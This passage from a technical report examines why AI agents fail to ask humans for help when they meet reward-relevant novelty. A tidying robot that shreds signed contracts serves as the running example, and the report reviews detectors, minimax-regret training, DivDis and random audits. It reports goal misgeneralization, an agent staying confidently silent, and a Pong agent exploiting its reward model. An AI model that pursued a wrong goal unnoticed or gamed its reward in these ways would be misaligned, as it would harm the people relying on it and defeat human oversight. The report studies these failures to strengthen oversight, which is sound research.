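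Ordinary triggers for asking for help came close to the best achievable performance in three environments. In one of them, a grid world with deadly lava, the agent was usually confident on safe ground and unsure at the lava's edge, so low confidence was a good sign of danger. Confidence is a poor guide when an agent skilfully pursues the wrong goal, because the agent can run past the coin it was meant to collect without becoming unsure.

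YRC-Bench doesn't test that second situation in CoinRun. Its agents trained on easy levels and were tested on hard ones, and the same rule determined where the coin was in both. The benchmark also used simulated experts.

Triggers based on the agent's logits beat Deep-SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, but this comparison may be flawed. The main text correctly treats large distances as anomalies, but in the appendix the agent asks when the anomaly score is below the threshold. If the code did the same, the agent was asking in the most familiar states.

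A developer must also choose a threshold before seeing the new environment. Danesh and colleagues did this by simulating the situation, with a less trained copy of the agent standing in for the agent and the original agent standing in for the expert. In most environments, these thresholds worked about as well as ones chosen with test data, but CoinRun was one of two clear exceptions. The researchers also left out environments where they couldn't make the simulation realistic enough, which probably makes the method look more reliable than it is.

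### Choosing comparisons by disagreement

Random choice can also beat an uncertainty score during training. Christiano and colleagues found this on some tasks when they compared it with choosing pairs by disagreement. For the disagreement method, they normally generated ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and picked those for which three reward predictors' preferences varied most. They tested random choice with simulated answers, in five runs of each robot task and usually three runs of each Atari game.

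Christiano and colleagues don't explain the harm, but the Bradley-Terry formula suggests one possible cause. Suppose three predictors estimate that one option's reward exceeds the other's by −1, 0 and 1 points. The predicted preferences are 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73, so the pair looks very uncertain, although people may barely care which option wins. Suppose the predictors then estimate that shredding a contract leads the alternative by 9, 10 and 11 points. The estimates differ by just as much, but all three preferences are above 0.999 and their variance is close to zero. If the agent asks only about high-variance pairs, people would see many near-ties and never the pair with the contract.

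The budget rule applies here too, so selecting by disagreement beats random selection only if it picks pairs worth labelling more often than it picks the average pair. It fails that test for pairs on which all three predictors make the same mistake, because the predictors agree, as they did in ensembles of reward models.

### Why silence persists

People's answers can correct false alarms because the agent asked, but a missed question produces no answer to learn from. Suppose the tidying robot adds every answer to its training data. It asks about the new carpet, people reply that the carpet doesn't matter, and after enough replies the carpet becomes familiar. When the robot shreds a contract without asking, no comparison involving a signed contract enters the data, so the weight on signatures isn't updated and the next contract gets the same score.

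In the budget example, suppose the robot learns to treat the carpet as ordinary, so its flag rate there falls from 80% to 5%. The total number of questions falls by 60%, from 1,253 to 503, but the robot still misses 92 reward-relevant steps. A developer who tracked only the number of questions would conclude that the robot needed less help.

A fixed trigger always makes the same decision about inputs with the same features, so an 8% flag rate on reward-relevant steps doesn't mean that each contract has an 8% chance of prompting a question. The eight useful questions might all concern smoke in the corridor, while the agent shreds every contract without asking. In that case, waiting for more contracts doesn't help. If the agent instead asks at random on 1% of steps, the chance that it asks at least once in 100 encounters with a contract is 63%, which is why random audits are a possible remedy.

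Neither CoinRun study tested this loop. In Trinh and colleagues' study, the agent took the expert's action for one step but did not learn from it, and they list learning from the help as future work. The nearest experimental evidence comes from Christiano and colleagues, who tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. As the policy improved, it reached situations unlike those that people had judged, and the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. There, the researchers had stopped asking for comparisons, whereas a falsely confident robot would stop asking by itself, but in both cases the reward model gets no labels for the new situations.

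Even the standard version of the method asks less often over time. Each time the number of steps doubles, people answer questions about half as often. That saves effort once the reward model is good, but it reduces the chance of catching an error that appears late.

Someone may eventually notice that a contract is missing and tell the robot's developers. If people connect the loss with the shredder, the report would supply the label the developers lacked, but only after the contract was destroyed.

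## Which remedies make hidden novelty visible, and at what cost?

By the time someone reports a missing contract, it is too late to save it. To catch the next one in time, developers need to know why the detector missed the first. If the network's features don't capture the signature, developers need different features. If they do, a different score may be enough. Even a detector that works doesn't tell the robot which action people prefer, so some remedies change what the robot learns about reward, or when it asks them.

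### A second network that never learned the task

Developers can keep features that training would discard by adding a second network and never training it on the task. Yang and colleagues, who described domain feature collapse, tested a version called domain filtering, which checks each image in two steps:

1. An unchanged DINOv2 network computes the image's features, and the filter computes the nearest-neighbour score from them, with k set to 50. It flags the image if the distance is larger than for 99% of the training images.
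2. Images that pass go to an ordinary detector, which uses the features of the network trained for the task.

The table shows the share of familiar images that a detector flags when it catches 95% of OOD images, averaged over ten datasets for a ResNet50.

| Detector | New classes, no filter | New classes, with filter | Other domains, no filter | Other domains, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 64.4% | 64.3% | 25.8% | 2.5% |
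| ReAct | 71.9% | 72.3% | 47.7% | 4.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 59.9% | 60.0% | 16.2% | 11.8% |

The filter greatly reduces errors on inputs from other domains for two of the detectors, but makes almost no difference to errors on new classes within the same domain. It would probably flag a photograph of a corridor if the robot had only ever seen desks, but it would not flag a contract, because a contract belongs to the same domain as the drafts.

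Filtering requires running a second network on every image. By design, it also flags about 1% of familiar images, which leads to about 100 unnecessary questions in 10,000 steps. Unusual training images can make these false alarms much more common. Outliers in the rock photographs stretched the threshold so far that catching 95% of images from other domains meant flagging 52.5% of the familiar ones. Lowering the cut-off from 99% to 98% of training images reduced this to 27.9%.

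Developers can't avoid the second network by training DINOv2 on the task, because its features then lose domain information. A different training objective, which pulls together the features of images in the same class and pushes apart those of images in different classes, didn't solve the problem either. Without the filter, the nearest-neighbour score still flagged 32.9% of familiar images when catching 95% of images from other domains.

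The equivalent for a reward model would be to keep an unchanged copy of the language model it started from and compute OOD scores from the copy's features. Yang and colleagues tested only image classifiers.

### What the features leave unexplained

Sivaprasad and Fritz measure how much of an input the network's features fail to account for. They use a B-cos network, in which a unit responds strongly only when its input points in nearly the same direction as its weights. For any one image x, the whole network reduces to a single linear transformation, from which they compute θ(x), the pattern in the image that produced the output. The novelty score is

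G(x) = 1 − cos(angle between θ(x) and x)

They add this to an ordinary score based on distance from the training features. If the network responds only to a sheet's outline and creases, a signature raises G because it is part of the image but not of the pattern.

The signature may not raise G by much. Suppose the explained part of the image has length 10 and the signature adds an unexplained part of length 2 at right angles to it. The cosine is 10/√104, so G, which is one minus the cosine, is about 0.02. If a new carpet adds an unexplained part of length 10 instead, G is about 0.29. A large harmless change in the pixels can therefore raise G more than a small important one.

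Sivaprasad and Fritz can also compute the score at a later layer, using that layer's features in place of pixels. They used pixels for small physical defects, a middle layer for very different kinds of objects, and the last possible layer for similar kinds. A developer therefore has to guess what kind of novelty to expect, and a later layer can reveal the signature only if earlier layers have preserved some trace of it.

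Adding the novelty score helps detect some objects that closely resemble familiar ones. Sivaprasad and Fritz paired each CIFAR-10 class with the CIFAR-100 class that was hardest to distinguish from it. With the score added, detection performance rose from 0.78 to 0.91 for wolves among dogs and from 0.87 to 0.96 for kangaroos among birds, but stayed at 0.83 for pickup trucks among trucks.

Their summary figures need more caution. They report about 40% fewer missed anomalies on three benchmarks, but they set the thresholds using the correct answers and call the errors false negatives in one place and false positives in another. They also claim an average lead of more than 2.5 points over the next best method, but their results for the eight datasets average 94.6, not the 95.3 they print, and the lead is about 0.7 points.

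### Features that the last layer suppresses

In some cases the late features do contain the signature, but the last layer gives it almost no weight. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) call this attenuation in *COSTARR*. Small weights let a classifier ignore features that matter only for other classes, but they also hide unexpected features in a new object.

Suppose a draft has the features (6, 4, 0) and a contract has (6, 4, 5), where the third feature responds to signatures. If the weights for "paper" are 1, 1 and 0.02, the logits are 10 and 10.1, so the contract counts as slightly more familiar than the draft. COSTARR joins the features before and after multiplication by the weights into one list, then measures the cosine similarity between that list and the class average. If the class average equals the draft's list, the similarity is 1 for the draft and 0.90 for the contract. COSTARR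 rescales these to 1 and 0.95 and multiplies each by its normalised logit. If the normalised logits are proportional to the raw ones, the contract's final score is about 4% lower than the draft's.

Rabinowitz and colleagues tested COSTARR on five networks trained on ImageNet. They measured overall accuracy on known and unknown images together, with thresholds chosen on separate data that included unknown objects. On NINCO, a set of new objects selected to avoid overlap with ImageNet, COSTARR beat the best competing method by 3.0 percentage points with one transformer, 1.8 with a ResNet-50 and 0.1 with a large convolutional network.

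Most of the benefit seems to come from the unattenuated features. In a related test with the transformer, similarity based on those features alone scored 0.809, compared with 0.812 for the full method.

COSTARR adds almost no computation to a trained network, but it needs a linear output layer and an average for each class. Reward models often have a linear output layer but no classes, so developers would have to use a single average for all training outcomes or group the outcomes in some other way. Nobody has shown that either approach works. COSTARR also can't help if training has already removed the signature from the features.

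### Training where the goals come apart

If developers can change the training, they can make the difference affect reward before deployment. In CoinRun, putting the coin in random places in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. But developers don't usually know which variation to add. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses a second algorithm to search for it.

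The search uses regret, which is the best possible return in a level minus the policy's return. Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed set of levels. Minimax-regret training minimises the highest average regret an adversary can cause by choosing the levels.

Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and one training office in 1,000 contains a contract. A robot that shreds every contract loses at most 0.001 on average, so if training stops once the policy is within 0.01 of the best average return, it can stop with the robot still shredding contracts. An adversary would choose only offices with contracts, where the robot's regret might be close to 1.

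Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy close enough to the minimax-regret optimum can't have this failure:

1. Assume the policy can observe which level it is in. Then some policy acts optimally in every level, so its regret is zero everywhere.
2. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero.
3. A policy within ε of that optimum has an average regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels, including the mixture it meets in deployment.

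If the policy can't observe everything about the level, the guarantee is weaker.

The experiments used three kinds of maze. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was almost always in the top left corner during training. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to go to the corner unless about 10% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. Methods that kept replaying high-regret levels worked when only 1% did. The most advanced method, which also edited the levels, worked in all three kinds of maze at every nonzero proportion tested, down to one level in 100,000. But it relied on calculating the best possible return exactly, which can be done in small mazes but rarely elsewhere.

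The results were less reliable when returns were estimated. In a maze with keys and chests, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training because its regret estimates were biased. If no training level separated the two goals, the adversary had no such level to replay, and editing helped only if it could create one.

The method also assumes a reliable reward in the unusual levels, which the tidying robot lacks. If the adversary calculated regret from the robot's reward model, shredding the contract would have zero regret, so the adversary would not favor offices with contracts. People would still have to judge some outcomes that involve contracts, though minimax regret can reduce how many.

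### Outlier exposure and an "other" class

When the problem is the score, developers can show the network examples of unfamiliar things. Outlier exposure adds a term to the training loss:

loss = error on training images + α × error on outliers

The network is trained to give every class the same probability on outliers, which is 10% each when there are ten classes. Li and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 this way, with α at 0.5 and varied other photographs as outliers. It detected most sets of new objects better than a network with standard training, but was no better at detecting handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers.

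Outlier exposure did more harm when familiar objects looked different. Li and colleagues tested the network on photographs of the same classes from other collections and on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur. Outlier exposure reduced its accuracy by over 10%. The network had learned to be uncertain about a wide range of images, including some it would otherwise have classified correctly. An agent with this problem could ask more unnecessary questions after a change of carpet, and make worse decisions when it didn't ask.

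Adding an "other" class gives the network a direct way to reject an input. An ordinary "other" class depends on the examples used to train it, unlike the extra class described earlier, whose special formula guaranteed rejection far from the data. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network correctly classified bottles and cans as "other", but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

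If the robot's developers used staplers and mugs as outliers, it would probably still treat the contract as a draft. Signed contracts would work much better as outliers, but developers who had thought of contracts could ask people what to do with them. Outlier exposure is most useful against novelty that developers can at least roughly anticipate.

Combining existing scores takes less effort but is less dependable. Li and colleagues added normalised MSP and Mahalanobis scores, which improved detection of textures for some networks but gave no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist. Adding scores also can't reveal novelty that the features don't capture.

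### Detectors that report the kind of shift

A robot could ask better questions if its detector distinguished smoke from a new carpet. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* includes a proof that a single score can't do this in general. Many different inputs usually share the same score, so their relative frequencies can change without changing the distribution of scores. For example, if carpets and contracts both score 7, ten new carpets in an office produce the same scores as ten contracts.

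The proposed method, DISC, uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. DISC records how the denoised image differs from the original at many steps, using several similarity measures. With a model trained on butterfly images, a structural measure separated flipped and partly blacked-out images from ordinary ones. Perceptual similarity fell more sharply for CIFAR photographs than for partly blacked-out images. Combining the measures can reveal differences that a single one would miss.

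In experiments on images and tabular data, the paper reports that its method performed at least as well as leading methods at detection and could also identify the kind of shift. But repeated denoising takes more computation than reading a score from a trained classifier. Labeling a pattern "smoke" rather than "unfamiliar group 3" also requires examples of smoke.

A diffusion model can fail to flag unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues tested one trained on ImageNet, using its denoising error as a single score. It failed badly on textures, partly because it could reconstruct many of them accurately without having trained on them. They also point out that a rare input may not be relevant. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of pictures from each of 1,000 dog breeds, and the same total number of cat pictures, split equally among ten breeds. A model that learns how common each breed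 is will rate every dog as 100 times rarer than a cat, although both are familiar.

### Why more data can hide novelty

Bayesian methods and ensembles estimate epistemic uncertainty. For a classifier, the usual calculation is

total uncertainty = average uncertainty of each model + disagreement between models

The second term is the epistemic part. As training data accumulate, fewer models remain plausible and their predictions differ less. Li and colleagues point out that with unlimited data this term would disappear, yet the world would still contain new kinds of things. They illustrated this with a Bayesian output layer that distinguished aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, OOD detection got worse and approached the performance of a network with a single set of weights.

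The Laplace formula for reward models shows how this could happen to the robot. Raising the number of comparisons about shredding from 10,000 to a million cuts the uncertainty about shredding a draft from 0.01 to 0.001. If the contract has the same features as the draft, the uncertainty about shredding it falls just as much, even though nobody has compared outcomes for any contract.

But more data don't always reduce uncertainty about what is new. If the network has a signature feature that never differed between the drafts being compared, its uncertainty stays at about 32 (with λ at 0.001), however many drafts people judge. Li and colleagues' argument applies fully only when the familiar data determine all the weights.

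Real data may come close to that by accident. Suppose specks of ink make the signature feature differ by 0.01 within each comparison. The uncertainty about a full signature falls from 32 to about 1 after 10,000 comparisons, and to about 0.1 after a million. The formula treats reward as proportional to the feature, so it counts harmless specks as evidence that signatures don't matter.

Five separately trained networks avoid that formula, but they take about five times the computation of one and can still all make the same error. A Bayesian last layer takes much less computation, but it is limited to that layer's features.

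Distance-aware networks address the loss of features directly. One such design, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, dates from 2020. It limits how much each layer can shrink or stretch differences, so that for any two inputs x and x′,

a × ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖ ≤ b × ‖x − x′‖

where a and b are positive constants. An output layer then gives higher uncertainty to inputs whose features are far from the training data. Since a is above zero, two different inputs can't have identical features.

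The guarantee concerns distance between inputs, which may have little to do with reward. Suppose a is 0.5, b is 2, a signature changes an image by 2 units, and a new carpet changes it by 40. The signature then moves the features by 1 to 4 units, and the carpet moves them by 20 to 80. The signed contract and a draft would no longer have identical features, but the robot would still rate the carpet as much more novel than the signature.

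### Larger models

Pretraining large networks on varied data teaches them more features, and Li and colleagues consider it a useful remedy. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, a detector that scores images by their largest logit accepted 84.6% of ImageNet-OOD images when it used a small ResNet-18. It accepted 44.8% when it used ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a much larger network trained on 142 million images.

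That is a large improvement, but the bigger network still missed nearly half of the new objects. In the largest model they tested, Li and colleagues attributed over 5% error to indistinguishable features, because even a reference classifier that had seen examples of the new objects had an AUROC below 0.95. This error had fallen very slowly with model size, though the 5% isn't a proven limit because the reference classifier is linear. That classifier also did much better than the best ordinary detector, so larger models don't remove the problem of choosing the right features.

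Some apparent gains from scale may come from earlier training on the test objects. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found that performance on ImageNet-OOD rose suddenly among those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, while their accuracy on ImageNet barely changed. ImageNet-OOD is drawn from ImageNet-21K, so these models had already trained on the supposedly new objects. That helps if an agent will meet the same objects in use, but the rise is little evidence of how well the models would detect objects missing from both collections.

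For the tidying robot, a larger pretrained model is more likely to have a feature for signatures. The developers must still keep later training from weakening that feature, and they need comparisons that show when signatures matter.

### Finding where plausible rewards disagree

Even with good features, the training offices can't tell the robot whether to shred loose paper or only waste. Ordinary ensembles may not reveal this ambiguity, because every member can learn the same simple rule. DivDis (short for "diversify and disambiguate"), a method that Lee, Yao and Finn introduced for classifiers in 2022, makes the alternatives differ on purpose. Adapted to rewards, it would work like this:

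1. Collect unlabelled states from the new setting, such as photographs of sheets in the new office.
2. Train several reward functions that all fit the existing comparisons, and add a penalty when their predictions on the new states depend on one another.
3. Ask a person about the states on which the functions disagree most, and discard the functions that the answers contradict.

One function might give a high reward for shredding any loose sheet, and another only for shredding unsigned sheets. Their rewards match in every training office but differ for shredding the signed contract, so one question about the contract can decide between them. Unlike an OOD detector, this method looks for differences that change the predicted reward, so the new carpet doesn't lead to a question if both functions favor the same actions on it.

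The functions can disagree about signatures only if their inputs contain information about the signature. If they share features that leave it out, the penalty would push them to disagree about something else, such as the colour of the floor. Training each function on the original images gives it a chance to learn the missing feature, but takes more computation.

The number of possible reward functions is another difficulty. If ten features never varied in training, and each might or might not be a reason to keep a sheet, 1,024 reward functions fit the data equally well. Identifying the right one could take ten yes-or-no questions, even if they were perfectly chosen, and two functions represent only one way of dividing the possibilities.

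The robot also has to see the relevant states before it acts. If one sheet in 1,000 is a contract, a random sample of 500 sheets has a 61% chance of containing none. DivDis could then resolve every disagreement in the sample without answering the signature question. Applying DivDis to a reward model is this report's inference, since it was originally designed to classify inputs.

### Random audits

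Every remedy so far depends on some feature, example or score that picks out the novelty. A random audit avoids this by having the agent ask a person about a small fixed share of its decisions, chosen at random regardless of their OOD score. Random asking did surprisingly well in CoinRun, and it can also be used to measure how often the trigger fails.

Suppose developers randomly select n decisions on which the trigger stayed silent, and people check whether the agent should have asked. Let m be the miss rate, the share of silent decisions on which it should have. If the audits are independent, the probability of finding no misses is

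(1 − m)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of m that makes this probability 0.05. For large n, it is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if 300 audits find no misses, the bound is about 1%. A true rate above that would produce no misses in 300 audits less than 5% of the time, but the true rate need not be 1%.

A 1% bound may be far too high when mistakes do a lot of damage. In the office, asking takes one minute and shredding a contract wastes 10,000 minutes. In the table, every miss counts as a shredded contract.

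| Audits without a miss | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Expected loss per silent decision at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 minutes |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 minutes |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 minute |

The bound alone justifies not asking a question only after about 30,000 clean audits. In general, the number required is about 3L/c, where L is the loss from a miss and c is the loss from asking a question.

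A small number of audits will probably include no rare cases. If one silent decision in 10,000 concerns a contract, 300 audits have a 3% chance of including one. The robot could shred every contract it met and still usually pass the test. The bound on how often misses occur is still correct, but it doesn't limit the harm they cause.

The calculation also assumes that the audited decisions represent future ones. Three hundred checks on one pile of drafts are not independent evidence about the whole office, and a year of clean audits doesn't cover a new department that handles contracts. Auditors can also overlook misses. If they notice only 80% of them, 300 clean audits give a bound of 1.25% instead of 1%.

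Developers can concentrate the audits on actions that can't be undone. The robot may not recognise a contract, but its software can detect when the next action is shredding. Suppose the robot takes 10,000 steps, of which 500 are shreddings. Auditing 1% of all steps requires 100 questions. Auditing 10% of shreddings and 0.1% of other steps requires about 60, and makes the robot ten times as likely to ask about any given contract.

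At a 10% audit rate, the robot still shreds an average of nine contracts before an audit turns one up. If it kept sheets in a tray for a week before shredding them, people could search the tray as soon as an audit turned up a contract, and might recover some of the others.
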